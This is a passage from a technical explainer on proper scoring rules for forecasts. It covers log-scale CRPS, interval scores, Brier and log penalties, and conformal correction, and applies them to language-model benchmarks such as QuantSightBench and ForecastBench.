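An evaluator can fix the scale problem by taking the logarithm of both the forecast and the outcome before calculating CRPS, as in the worked example above. Nobody has to submit a new forecast, because a 90% chance of fewer than 1,000 cases is also a 90% chance that the base-10 logarithm of the case count will be below 3. The score remains proper because the evaluator has only redefined the quantity to predict.

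Taking the logarithm of the forecast and outcome before computing CRPS can favor a different forecast than taking the logarithm of the finished score. Bosse and colleagues simulated an outcome whose logarithm had a standard deviation of 1 and scored forecasts that stated standard deviations from 0.1 to 2. The forecast that stated 1 had the best average score under both ordinary CRPS and CRPS on the log scale. When they instead took the logarithm of each ordinary CRPS score, the forecast that stated 0.9 did best. Taking the logarithm of a score exaggerates differences between very good scores relative to differences between bad ones, so it favors slightly overconfident forecasts.

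The transformation also can't depend on the outcome. Dividing a forecast by the last observed value is fine, but dividing it by the outcome can make the score improper.

CRPS on the log scale measures relative error for whole distributions. It also scores an epidemic's predicted growth rate, as log error does for single numbers. For a 14-day forecast of case counts, dividing the natural-log CRPS by 14 gives the CRPS for the average daily growth rate.

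Another advantage of the log scale is that it gives questions of different sizes similar weight when uncertainty grows in proportion to the quantity. If the standard deviation is always 20% of the expected value, a perfect forecaster's CRPS on the natural-log scale is about 0.11, whether the expected value is a hundred or a million.

As with single numbers, zeros require adding a constant to every forecast and outcome. This table shows how its size changes the weight of two misses, using single-number forecasts to keep the arithmetic simple:

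| Constant added | Forecast 0, actual 9 | Forecast 10,000, actual 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.1 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.69 |

The penalty for missing nine cases is 13 times the penalty for missing 10,000 with the smallest constant, and about an eighth of it with the largest. Bosse and colleagues give the rule of thumb that the constant makes little difference to values more than five times its size and a negligible difference to those more than fifty times its size. They suggest plotting the average score by location for several constants, then choosing one that gives small and large locations the intended weights.

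The choice of scale does not affect comparisons between forecasters under the log score. Measuring the outcome y by its natural logarithm multiplies every forecaster's density at the outcome by y. Every log penalty then falls by ln y, so the differences between forecasters stay the same. Changing minutes to seconds adds ln 60, or about 4.1, to every penalty.

### What changed in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub

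Bosse and colleagues tested the effect on forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly predictions of cases and deaths from many research teams. They compared seven models in 32 locations over 92 weeks, from March 2021 to December 2022, and focused on forecasts made two weeks ahead.

Teams submitted 23 quantiles, from the 1% to the 99% quantile, instead of complete distributions. The Hub therefore uses the weighted interval score, which approximates CRPS by averaging the pinball loss over the K quantiles and doubling it:

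weighted interval score = (2/K) × (sum of the pinball losses)

When a forecast gives only a median, the weighted interval score equals the absolute error. The score can also be split into penalties for the forecast's width, overprediction and underprediction, which help explain why a model did badly.

The log score would be hard to use here. Bracher and colleagues note that it needs a density, and quantiles don't give one beyond the outermost pair. With more than 50 US states and territories to forecast, about one outcome a week should fall outside that pair even if the model is perfectly calibrated. To score those outcomes, the evaluator would have to assume a shape for the tail, and the penalty would depend on that assumption.

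On the ordinary scale, large outbreaks dominated the European scores. In the relationship fitted to two-week case forecasts, a forecast of 100,000 cases scored about 3,200 times as high as a forecast of 10. After Bosse and colleagues added 1 and took natural logarithms, the two scores differed by a factor of about two.

The Hub's own ensemble, which combines the teams' forecasts, stayed in first place on both scales. Among the case forecasts, two other models changed the most:

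- **ILM-EKF** did better on the log scale. It had often overshot, and overshooting costs less in relative terms.
- **The Hub's baseline model** did worse. It often gave a substantial probability to zero cases, which makes a forecast extremely wide on a log scale.

For a single place, week and target, the models mostly kept the same order on both scales, although agreement weakened for forecasts further ahead. The overall rankings changed because the averages on the two scales weighted places and weeks differently. Models that do well at the peak of an epidemic in a large country don't always do well in a small country when numbers are low.

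Bracher and colleagues defend the ordinary weighting by arguing that large outbreaks should count for more. That is a good argument for a health ministry allocating resources, but a weaker one for someone who wants to know which model best describes how epidemics behave.

The test is less informative about extreme errors because Bosse and colleagues removed a few wildly wrong forecasts, under 0.2% for each model, that had an excessive influence on the averages. They say that a regular evaluation should usually keep such forecasts. An evaluator worried about rare, huge misses should certainly keep them.

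### OpenEstimate

The same scores apply when language models state distributions. *OpenEstimate* tests models on 178 statistics that are unlikely to appear in their training data, such as the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. Of these, 43 come from job listings on Glassdoor, 61 from PitchBook's data on company finance and 74 from a US health survey. Most describe a subgroup defined by one to three randomly chosen conditions, each of which has to shift the average noticeably. The model gives a normal, lognormal or beta distribution for the true value.

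As a baseline, the benchmark draws five random records from the group in question, for instance five patients, and estimates the statistic from those. It then compares the model with the baseline in three ways:

1. The error ratio is the model's mean absolute error, using the mean of its distribution as the estimate, divided by the baseline's.
2. The win rate is the share of questions on which the model's estimate is closer to the truth.
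3. The CRPS ratio is the model's average CRPS divided by the baseline's. Below 1, the model is better.

The experiment used six models that are now old. Their CRPS ratios were:

| Model | Jobs | Health | Company finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | **2.42** | **1.17** | 1.01 |
| o3-mini | 3.17 | 1.35 | **0.99** |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.50 | 1.65 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 3.31 | 1.86 | 1.10 |
| Llama 70B | 4.56 | 2.76 | 1.13 |
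| Llama 8B | 10.56 | 19.17 | 2.74 |

Only one of the 18 ratios is below 1. But o4-mini's estimate was closer than the baseline's on 74.3% of the health questions, 50.8% of the finance questions and 37.0% of the job questions. Its CRPS on the health questions was still 17% worse than a sample of five patients would give. On the error ratio, too, most models were no better than the baseline on average, and some were significantly worse.

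One possible reason is that a win rate, like an average rank, ignores the size of a miss. It also ignores the width of the distribution, which affects CRPS. Another is that the two ratios compare averages of raw errors, so within a domain the statistics with the largest numbers count most. Dividing by the baseline after averaging removes the units from the final ratio, but it doesn't give each question equal weight. Calculating the ratio for each question and taking a geometric mean would come closer to equal weighting.

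A mistake in units can greatly worsen an uncapped score. The researchers left Llama 8B out of their main analysis because it misread the units, and its average error was orders of magnitude larger than the other models'.

The number of records needed to match a model also varies by subject. When the baseline used 30 records instead of five, o4-mini's win rate fell to 37.8% on health and 8.7% on jobs but stayed at 50.8% on company finance. Perhaps a few huge companies dominate the company finance averages, so a sample of 30 often misses them too.

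A model that loses to the baseline can still be useful. Combining o4-mini's distribution with the five records gave a better estimate than the records alone on about 70% of questions in every domain. None of the three metrics measures this benefit, because each is computed from the model's forecast alone.

### ScoringBench

*ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) tests on a larger scale whether rankings depend on which score is used. It evaluates 51 models on 101 datasets in which the task is to predict one column of a table from the others, such as a house's price from its size and location. The strongest models are pretrained and output whole distributions, although the usual benchmarks for such models score only point estimates.

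The table shows where some models placed in September 2026 under three metrics: CRPS; a score for the model's 90% range; and root mean squared error (RMSE), which uses only a point estimate. The places are based on average ranks across the datasets.

| Model | CRPS | Score for 90% range | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE Tabular | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TabPFN v3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| TabPFN v2.5, fine-tuned on a logarithmic relative of CRPS | 3 | 3 | 3 |
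| TabPFN v2.5, fine-tuned on squared error | 14 | 18 | 5 |
| TabPFN v2.5, fine-tuned on the score for a 90% range | 26 | 17 | 28 |
| TabPFN v2.6 | 28 | 28 | 22 |

The top three places are the same on all three scores. Further down, the score used in training affects the rankings. The version trained on squared error ranks fifth on RMSE but 18th on the score for ranges, while the version trained on the range score gets its best result on that score and does poorly on the other two.

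Those jumps are less dramatic than they look, because more than a third of the entries are fine-tuned versions of the same model, and a small change in score can move one of them past many that are nearly identical. Landsgesell and colleagues classify the difference between the winner and every other model in this table as negligible. However, their measure pools raw scores from datasets with different units, which could hide a consistent gap on datasets with small numbers. EXAONE Tabular is the top choice on this leaderboard under all three metrics, but someone deciding how to fine-tune TabPFN v2.5 would need to know which metric matters to them.

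## Scoring a stated range

A range is easier to ask for than a full predictive distribution, and models sometimes give a range without being asked. When *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked GPT-5.1 for the population of Montreal in 2027, the model answered about 4.76 million and added a plausible range of 4.52 to 4.96 million.

The obvious check on answers like "90% sure it lies between L and U" is to count how often the range holds the true value:

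coverage = (number of true values inside their ranges) / (number of questions)

If a model says 90% every time, its coverage should be close to 90%.

Coverage doesn't measure the width of a range, so a model can raise it by giving wider ranges. A model could reach exactly 90% coverage by answering "between zero and infinity" on nine questions out of ten and giving a range that is certain to miss on the tenth. Coverage also doesn't measure the size of a miss. If the true value is 1,000,000, a range that stops at 990,000 and one that stops at 1,000 both count as misses.

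### The interval score

The interval score deals with both problems by adding a penalty for misses to the width of the range. If α is the probability left outside the range (0.1 for a 90% range) and y is the true value, the score is

- U − L if y is inside the range,
- (U − L) + (2/α) × (L − y) if y is below it,
- (U − L) + (2/α) × (y − U) if y is above it.

Lower scores are better. For a 90% range, 2/α is 20, so each unit by which the true value falls outside the range adds as much to the score as 20 units of width. The multiplier is 40 for a 95% range and 200 for a 99% range.

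The interval score equals the sum of the pinball losses at the two ends of the range, multiplied by 2/α. It is therefore proper, and a forecaster gets the best expected score on a 90% range by stating its own 5% and 95% quantiles.

In the job example (a 60% chance of taking 10 minutes, 25% of taking 20 and 15% of taking 200), a 90% range of 10 to 20 minutes has an expected score of 550, which is worse than the 190 for a range of 10 to 200. If the evaluator asks for a 50% range instead, the multiplier drops to 4 and the narrow range scores better, at 118 compared with 190.

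Asking only for "a 90% range" is ambiguous. The forecaster with the lognormal belief from earlier (median 1,000) could honestly answer "85 to 11,800" or "0 to 6,800", since each has a 90% chance of being right. The interval score rewards only the first. The QuantSightBench prompt doesn't specify how to split the remaining 10% between the two sides of the range. Asking for the 5% and 95% quantiles would be clearer.

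### The same score on logarithms

Like CRPS, the interval score depends on scale. Computing it on the logarithms of L, U and y removes this dependence and keeps the score proper. The width becomes ln(U/L), and the penalty for a miss becomes 2/α times ln(L/y) if y is below L, or 2/α times ln(y/U) if y is above U.

Suppose the true value is 1,000,000 and a model gives a 90% range of 100 to 1,000. On a log scale, the width of the range is ln 10 = 2.3. The true value is 1,000 times the top of the range, which adds a penalty of 20 × ln 1,000 = 138.2, so the total score is about 140.5. A range of 1,000 to 10,000,000 contains the true value, so its score is just its width, ln 10,000 = 9.2.

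| 90% range, true value 1,000,000 | Holds the true value? | Interval score on natural logarithms | Ordinary interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900,000 to 1,100,000 | Yes | 0.2 | 200,000 |
| 500,000 to 990,000 | No | 0.9 | 690,000 |
| 1,000 to 10,000,000 | Yes | 9.2 | 9,999,000 |
| 1,000 to 30,000,000 | Yes | 10.3 | 29,999,000 |
| 100 to 1,000 | No | 140.5 | 19,980,900 |
| 1 to 10 | No | 232.6 | 19,999,809 |

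Without logarithms, the range of 100 to 1,000 scores only twice as badly as 1,000 to 10,000,000, and better than 1,000 to 30,000,000, which contains the true value. The score without logarithms is also nearly the same for a range that is 1,000 times too low as for one that is 100,000 times too low.

On both scales, the range that just misses (500,000 to 990,000) scores better than the very wide ranges that contain the true value. That seems right for most purposes, but not if 990,000 was meant to be a safe upper limit.

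A range that starts at zero, such as "0 to 50 deaths", is infinitely wide on a log scale, so scoring it again requires an added constant or a different score.

Another way to handle mixed units is to compare systems only within each question. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does this for 23 combinations of language models and agent software. It leaves the weighted interval score in each question's own units, counts the lower score as a win, and turns the wins into a rating. Like any win rate, this rating doesn't reflect how far apart the two scores were.

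### QuantSightBench

Qin and Andriushchenko asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 questions drawn from news articles, with answers that became known between September 2025 and January 2026. One question was how large the 2025 silver supply deficit would be (the answer was 117.6 million ounces). In the main test, the models could search about 320,000 older articles before answering.

No model reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest, at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest, at 61.5%.

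Coverage fell as the true values got larger. For answers between 1 and 10, most models covered more than 80%. For answers above 100,000, most covered less than 65% and several less than 50%. Small answers may simply be easier to cover, since a range of 2 to 6 includes half of the whole numbers from 1 to 10. But the log interval score also got much worse for the largest answers, exceeding 10 for most models and reaching 23.7 for Gemini 3 Pro. If the logarithms are natural (the paper doesn't state the base), missing by a factor of ten adds 46 to the score for that range, so 23.7 is about what a model would score if half its ranges missed by that much.

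The two metrics rank some models differently. GPT-5.4 had slightly higher coverage than GPT-5.1 (75.3% against 74.6%), but GPT-5.1 had the better log interval score. Qin and Andriushchenko take this to mean that GPT-5.1 concentrates its ranges better. It could also mean that GPT-5.1's misses were smaller, because the score combines the width of the ranges with the penalties for misses. The coverage gap is about seven questions out of 1,000, which could easily be chance.

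Other pairs show larger differences:

| Test | Model | Coverage | Log interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| With search | GPT-5.4 | **75.3%** | 7.32 |
| With search | Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% | **7.00** |
| Background text only, low reasoning effort | GPT-5.1 | **77.1%** | **7.43** |
| Background text only, low reasoning effort | Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 7.45 |

In the last two rows, GPT-5.1's ranges contained the true value 12 percentage points more often than Opus 4.5's, but the two models scored almost the same. GPT-5.1's ranges must have been wider, or its misses larger, by enough to cancel the advantage.

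A handful of answers can also shift an average log interval score. Again assuming natural logarithms, seven tenfold misses across 1,000 questions would add 0.32 to the average, which equals the gap between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. It would help to report the average width and the average penalty separately, along with the share of ranges that miss by more than a factor of ten.

Specifying the confidence level in the prompt also matters. When the prompt left it out, GPT-5.4's coverage fell to 68.2% and its score rose to 11.44. Part of that increase is an unfair penalty, because the score still treated the model's ranges as 90% intervals.

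### FermiEval and ranges that don't widen

A model asked for a higher confidence level should give a wider range. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested this with FermiEval, a benchmark of Science Olympiad estimation questions, mainly on small, cheap models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model. On average, the models' 99% ranges contained the true value only about 65% of the time.

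GPT-4o-mini's coverage hardly depended on the level requested, at 63% for 90% ranges, 59% for 95% ranges and 64% for 99% ranges. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model behaves as if each answer draws on only a slice of its predictive distribution. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, a range covering 99% of the slice covers only 64% of the whole distribution. In theory, asking many times, then taking a low quantile of the lower ends and a high quantile of the upper ends, would recover the full range.

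The newer models in QuantSightBench widened their ranges when asked for 95% confidence instead of 80%, but not enough. The gap between requested and actual coverage grew as the requested level rose.

FermiEval's interval scores are in powers of ten. Models had to answer with whole-number exponents, so "3 to 5" means 1,000 to 100,000 and has a width of 2. One unit is a factor of ten, compared with about 2.7 on the natural-log scale, so GPT-4o-mini's score of 27.92 for 90% ranges is equivalent to about 64 in natural logarithms.

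The whole-number format also changes what a perfect score of zero means. The answer key records only powers of ten, so a model that answers "3 to 3", a range with no width, scores zero if the recorded answer is 3. On a continuous scale, the model would have to give the exact number to score zero.

Scores at different confidence levels aren't comparable either. GPT-4o-mini scored 27.92 for its 90% ranges and 237.57 for its 99% ranges, although coverage was nearly the same. Most of the increase comes from the larger penalty multiplier. Each power of ten by which a range misses the true value adds 20 to the score at the 90% level and 200 at the 99% level.

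### Too narrow, or in the wrong place?

More recent tests also find low coverage. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 400 statistics on health, personality and jobs. The models' 95% ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. Extra reasoning widened the ranges slightly but didn't significantly improve coverage.

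The question wording may have contributed. One of the study's example questions requests a percentage and "a 95% confidence interval". In a large survey, that interval reflects only sampling error and is usually narrow. A model that interpreted the question this way would report a much narrower range than its own uncertainty warranted.

In *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that analyze data, 95% ranges from 12 models contained the true value 39% of the time. The model with the best coverage on the benchmark's more realistic exam did not have the best overall score, but coverage on that exam was measured on only seven tasks per run.

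A wide range can still miss if it is in the wrong place. *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to predict how well algorithms would perform. The models' ranges were 8 to 27 times wider than the true ones but still usually missed. GPT-5's coverage was 15.4%, compared with 36.5% for ranges drawn at random.

The newest of these tests, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), included Claude Fable, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol among its 24 models. It paused a computer strategy game at turn 60, gave each model a written report on the game so far, and asked for quantiles of quantities such as the number of cities a civilization would have later. It then replayed the game 1,000 times from the same point, which shows what share of the outcomes a range covers. An ordinary forecasting question has only one outcome, so it shows only whether the range contained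 that outcome. The models' 90% ranges contained between 22% and 77% of the outcomes.

Lee and colleagues caution that low coverage alone doesn't show whether a range is too narrow or misplaced. Checking each quantile separately helps distinguish the two. Outcomes should exceed a 75% quantile no more than 25% of the time, but they exceeded it 56% of the time at 150 turns ahead, and 82% of the time at 20 weeks ahead on historical US measles data. The upper quantiles were too low in both cases, so an evaluator should count misses above and below the range separately.

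The models used low reasoning settings and saw only a summary of the game, not its full state. More reasoning might have helped. The missing information is a weaker excuse, since a forecaster who knows less should give wider ranges.

### When coverage is enough

Coverage alone can show that a model is overconfident, given enough questions. A model whose 90% ranges contain the answer 90% of the time would almost always score between 88% and 92% on 1,000 independent questions, so even Gemini 3.1 Pro's 79.1% is clear evidence of overconfidence. With only 20 questions, a well-calibrated model would get 15 or fewer right about 4% of the time, so 75% coverage would be only moderate evidence.

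Good coverage is weaker evidence in the model's favor. A model could reach 90% overall by covering 99% of small quantities and 81% of large ones, and the overall figure would then mislead anyone who relies on its ranges for large quantities. Breaking coverage down by size would reveal this, but wouldn't show whether the ranges are narrow enough to be useful.

Both ranking models and choosing between ways of producing ranges require the interval score. Epstein and colleagues also built ranges for GPT-4o-mini from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. For 90% ranges, this raised coverage from 63% to 85% but worsened the interval score from 27.92 to 33.32.

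### Correcting ranges with held-out questions

If a model's ranges are consistently too narrow, an evaluator can measure the problem on questions with known answers and then widen the ranges on new ones. This method is called conformal prediction. Epstein and colleagues use a version that works like this:

1. For each held-out question, calculate how far the true value lies outside the range. The number is negative if it lies inside.
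2. Sort these n distances from smallest to largest.
3. Take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. Move both ends of every new range outward by that amount.

Suppose there are nine held-out questions, the target is 80%, and the distances in powers of ten are −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 8. The eighth distance is 3, so a new range of 10³ to 10⁵ extends by three powers of ten at each end and becomes 10⁰ to 10⁸.

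If the new questions resemble the held-out ones, the corrected ranges will contain the true value at least 80% of the time on average, however bad the original ranges were. In FermiEval, the correction brought coverage close to the requested level for all three main models and improved every interval score. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 27.92 to 20.78 for 90% ranges and from 237.57 to 108.98 for 99% ranges.

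A score of 108.98 is still terrible. About 1% of the true values fall outside the corrected ranges, and the score adds 200 for each power of ten between a true value and the range it missed, so the penalties raise the average score by roughly twice the average size of a miss. So either the corrected ranges span more than 50 powers of ten on average, or the remaining misses average about 30 powers of ten or more. The coverage is right, but ranges spanning 50 powers of ten would be useless for almost any decision.

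Adding the same amount to every range makes sense on a log scale, but not when one question asks for a percentage and another for a salary. Hobor and colleagues therefore widen each range in proportion to its original width. They give the typical correction as a factor of 2 to 5, but their formula places each end of the new range that many original widths from the estimate, so the corrected range is 4 to 10 times as wide as the original. Coverage was then close to 95% in most cases.

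Their held-out sets had at most 30 questions for each model, reasoning level and subject. With 30 questions and a 95% target, the rule picks the largest distance, so one bad answer sets the width of every corrected range. With fewer than 19 questions, the rule's position falls beyond the end of the list, and there is no guarantee.

Range width is a fairer comparison once correction has given every model about the same coverage. *Can VLMs Reliably Assess Sidewalk Accessibility Attributes from Pedestrian-Level Imagery?* (2026) had models estimate sidewalk widths from photos. Their 90% ranges contained the measured width on 37% to 46% of images before correction and about 91% afterward, so the study compared the models only on how wide their ranges were. Even the best model's ranges extended about one meter in each direction. For one sidewalk, GPT-5.2's most common answer was 2.0 meters and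 its corrected range was 0.75 to 2.77 meters, which is too wide to check most sidewalks against accessibility rules.

Ranges with equal coverage can still miss mostly on one side. After a symmetric correction, 9.0% of the measured sidewalk widths fell below Gemini 3 Flash's ranges and only 0.4% fell above them. Overestimating the width is the more serious error for someone in a wheelchair.

Correction can also overshoot. *TEMPER* (2026), a model for forecasting data series, had 90% ranges that were too narrow. Doubling their width gave 91.7% coverage and an interval score of 15.07. A conformal correction gave 95.8% coverage but a worse score of 18.41, nearly all of it from width. (The coverage figures are all multiples of 1/24, which suggests a very small test.)

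The guarantee also fails when new questions differ from the held-out ones. Coverage in QuantSightBench fell as quantities got larger, so a correction learned mostly from small quantities would probably leave ranges for large ones too narrow.

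## Scoring the probability of a yes-or-no event

Some questions have no range to state, because the answer can only be yes or no. The forecaster gives a probability p that the event will happen, and the outcome o is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The two usual scores are

Brier score = (p − o)²

log penalty = −ln(probability given to what happened)

Lower is better for both. The probability in the second formula is p if the event happens and 1 − p if it doesn't.

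Both scores are strictly proper, as *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) notes for the Brier score. The Brier score is squared error with an outcome of 0 or 1, so if the true chance is q, the earlier formula for expected squared error becomes

expected Brier score = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

This expected penalty is lowest when p = q. The expected log penalty, −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), falls as p rises toward q and increases once p passes q, so q is the best report under the log penalty too.

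Some natural alternatives aren't proper. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster scored on absolute error has an expected error of 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%. Accuracy, the share of questions with a forecast on the right side of 50%, gives the same credit for 51% as for 99%.

The Brier score and log penalty differ most when a forecaster gave very little probability to what happened:

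| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.9801 | 4.61 |
| 0.01% | 0.9998 | 9.21 |
| 0 | 1 | infinite |

Going from 1% to 0.01% doubles the log penalty but raises the Brier score by only 2%.

### An event with a chance of 1 in 1,000

The table shows how much various wrong answers add to the expected score, compared with the right answer, when an event's true chance is 1 in 1,000.

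| Stated probability | Size of the error | Added to expected Brier score | Added to expected log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinitely too low | 0.0000010 | infinite |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 times too low | 0.00000098 | 0.0036 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 times too low | 0.00000081 | 0.0014 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 times too high | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |
| 1 in 10 | 100 times too high | 0.0098 | 0.10 |

The Brier score penalizes the tenfold overestimate about 80 times as heavily as the hundredfold underestimate. The penalty depends on the difference between the stated and true probabilities, and an estimate below 1 in 1,000 misses by at most 0.001. Even calling the event impossible barely worsens the average score.

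The log penalty responds much more to ratios, but it also treats the hundredfold underestimate as milder than the tenfold overestimate, by a factor of nearly two. (The next section covers losses built for rare failures.)

A second difficulty is that these are averages over many questions, and a real test may have too few. Suppose one forecaster correctly says 1 in 1,000 on a series of independent questions like this, while a rival says 1 in 100,000. The rival leads on both scores until one of the events happens, and there is a 37% chance that none will in 1,000 questions. After 3,000 questions, the rival still has a 5% chance of being ahead on the log penalty and a 20% chance of being ahead on the Brier score. The correct forecaster's expected lead reaches twice its standard error after about 6,500 questions on the log penalty and about 16,000 on the Brier score.

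Mistakes in recording the outcomes make this worse. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites an error rate of 1–5% when an AI search tool decided how questions had turned out. If 1% of outcomes are wrong, an event with a chance of 1 in 1,000 is recorded as happening about 1.1% of the time. A forecaster who says 1.1% will then score better than one who gives the true chance, under either metric.

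### How often the choice changes the ranking

On a single yes-or-no question, the Brier score and the log penalty always rank forecasters the same way, because both improve as the probability given to the actual outcome rises. Their rankings can differ when the scores are averaged over several questions. Suppose two forecasters each favor the correct answer on 19 questions out of 20. The bold one is 99.99% sure every time, and the cautious one is 75% sure every time. The bold forecaster has the better Brier score (0.050 against 0.088), but the cautious one has the better log penalty (0.34 against 0.46).

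Studies of real forecasters have often found that the choice of scoring rule hardly matters. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, scored the exams of 1,030 Stanford students, who had given a probability to each of four possible answers. The students' rankings by total log score and by quadratic score, which is the Brier score on another scale, had a correlation of 0.991. In an older experiment that Bickel describes, 72 people forecast stock prices, and the correlation was 0.864. Some people's ranks still shifted a lot.

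Merkle and Steyvers (2013), in *Choosing a Strictly Proper Scoring Rule*, argue that earlier studies found little difference between scoring rules because they compared only a few popular ones. Merkle and Steyvers applied a wide variety of strictly proper rules to forecasts of world events and found that the conclusions varied greatly depending on the rule. They recommend choosing a rule to suit the subject of the forecasts.

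These findings are compatible, because proper rules differ mainly in which probabilities they treat as important. For a small miss, the extra expected log penalty is roughly

(p − q)² / (2q(1 − q))

The extra Brier score is (p − q)². The extra log score is twice as large when q is 50% and about 500 times as large when q is 1 in 1,000. So rankings under the two scores should mostly agree if the forecasts stay between about 10% and 90%, but may not if many are close to 0 or 1. The Stanford students also knew that the log rule would determine their grades, which gave them a good reason to avoid extreme probabilities.

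In an example from Paleka and colleagues, half of a benchmark's 100 questions are coin tosses and the other half concern events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts all the rare events perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses, and has an average Brier score of 0.125. Another has no insight into the rare events but cuts the Brier score on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15, for an average of about 0.10. The second forecaster's score is clearly better, even though the first predicted half the questions perfectly. If the second forecaster's improvement comes from well-calibrated forecasts of 82% and 18% on the coin tosses, the two nearly tie under the log penalty, at 0.347 for the first and 0.338 for the second.

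The Brier and log scores both reward informative forecasts, which a check of calibration alone does not. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. Giving each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but useless. A forecaster who gives 10% to each of five favorites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else looks worse calibrated. But that forecaster has a lower Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099) and log penalty (0.032 against 0.056), and lower is better on both.

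### ForecastBench and questions of unequal difficulty

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. Half of its yes-or-no questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The other half, called dataset questions, ask about data series, such as whether a share price will have risen by a certain date.

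AI systems get new questions every two weeks, but the superforecasters answered theirs in 2024. According to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the latest models had no questions in common with them. A comparison of raw Brier scores could therefore reward whichever side had the easier questions, so the benchmark subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty:

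adjusted Brier score = (p − o)² − difficulty

*Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) explains how a question's difficulty is measured. For a market question, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price. If the market price is 60%, a forecaster says 70% and the event happens, the adjusted score is the forecaster's squared error minus the market's, or 0.09 − 0.16 = −0.07. A negative score means the forecaster beat the market. For a dataset question, the difficulty is estimated statistically from how all the forecasters did.

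On market questions, the adjustment keeps the score proper because the forecaster's answer doesn't affect the amount subtracted. But it assumes that a forecaster's performance relative to the market doesn't depend on how hard the questions are. In *The Copier Line*, a forum post that recalculates the benchmark's market scores, Dominus (2026) found that the average forecaster did better relative to the market on questions that were hard for the market. Correcting for this barely changed the superforecasters' result, because the mix of questions they answered happened not to give them this advantage.

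### The Brier Index

Brier scores are hard to interpret. In early 2026, the superforecasters' adjusted score was 0.086 and the best AI systems' was 0.103, and few readers could say whether that gap is large. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, proposed a new scale, which ForecastBench adopted in March 2026:

Brier Index = (1 − √(average Brier score)) × 100%

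Perfect foresight scores 100%, and always answering 50% scores 50%. The superforecasters scored 70.6% and the best AI systems 67.9%. A score of 70.6% means the superforecasters did as well as someone who gives a 70.6% probability to every event that happens and 29.4% to every event that doesn't. It is not the share of questions they got right.

The scale can change how large a gap looks. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, called superforecasters "almost 50% more accurate" than the nearest AI on market questions. It based this on Brier scores of 0.040 and 0.059, which it evidently misprinted as 0.40 and 0.59, since always answering 50% scores 0.25. The April 2026 leaderboard shows this gap as 80.3 against 75.8 on the Brier Index.

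Switching from the Brier score to the Brier Index did not change the ranking, because a lower average Brier score always gives a higher index. But it moved the institute's forecast of when AI will match superforecasters from March 2027 to May 2027. The institute makes this forecast by fitting a straight line to the best AI scores over time and extending it until it reaches the superforecasters' level.

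The forecast changed because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on the other. Lowering the Brier score from 0.10 to 0.09 adds 1.6 points to the index, while lowering it from 0.02 to 0.01 adds 4.1. Kučinskas and colleagues say they have no strong evidence that progress is closer to a straight line on one scale than on the other.

The two-month difference between the March and May dates is small compared with the other uncertainty. The 95% interval ran from February 2026 to January 2028 for the March date, and from April 2026 to May 2028 for the May date. An earlier extrapolation by Bastani and colleagues, also based on Brier scores, gave November 2026.

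In the first version of the post that introduced the index, Kučinskas and colleagues also wrongly argued that the index is strictly proper because it always ranks average scores in the same order as the Brier score. They withdrew the claim on March 5, 2026, after readers pointed out that the conclusion doesn't follow.

With a single question, the index is 1 minus the absolute error, so a forecaster who believes 70% gets the best expected score by reporting 100%. This happens because the index uses the square root of the average Brier score, and the expected value of a square root isn't the square root of the expected value. With more questions, the average Brier score varies less, so the incentive to exaggerate shrinks. In a simulation with ten independent questions, each with a true chance of 70%, the best answer was very close to 70%.

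ForecastBench scores each model on hundreds of questions, so the distortion there should be small. The benchmark also averages the Brier scores before taking the square root, and this order matters. Taking the square root of each question's score first would rank forecasters by average absolute error, which rewards answers of 0% and 100%.

### A score that moves when the forecasts don't

After subtracting the difficulty of each question, ForecastBench adds back roughly the average difficulty of the whole pool, which makes its published index resemble an ordinary Brier score. Everyone's index therefore changes as the pool changes.

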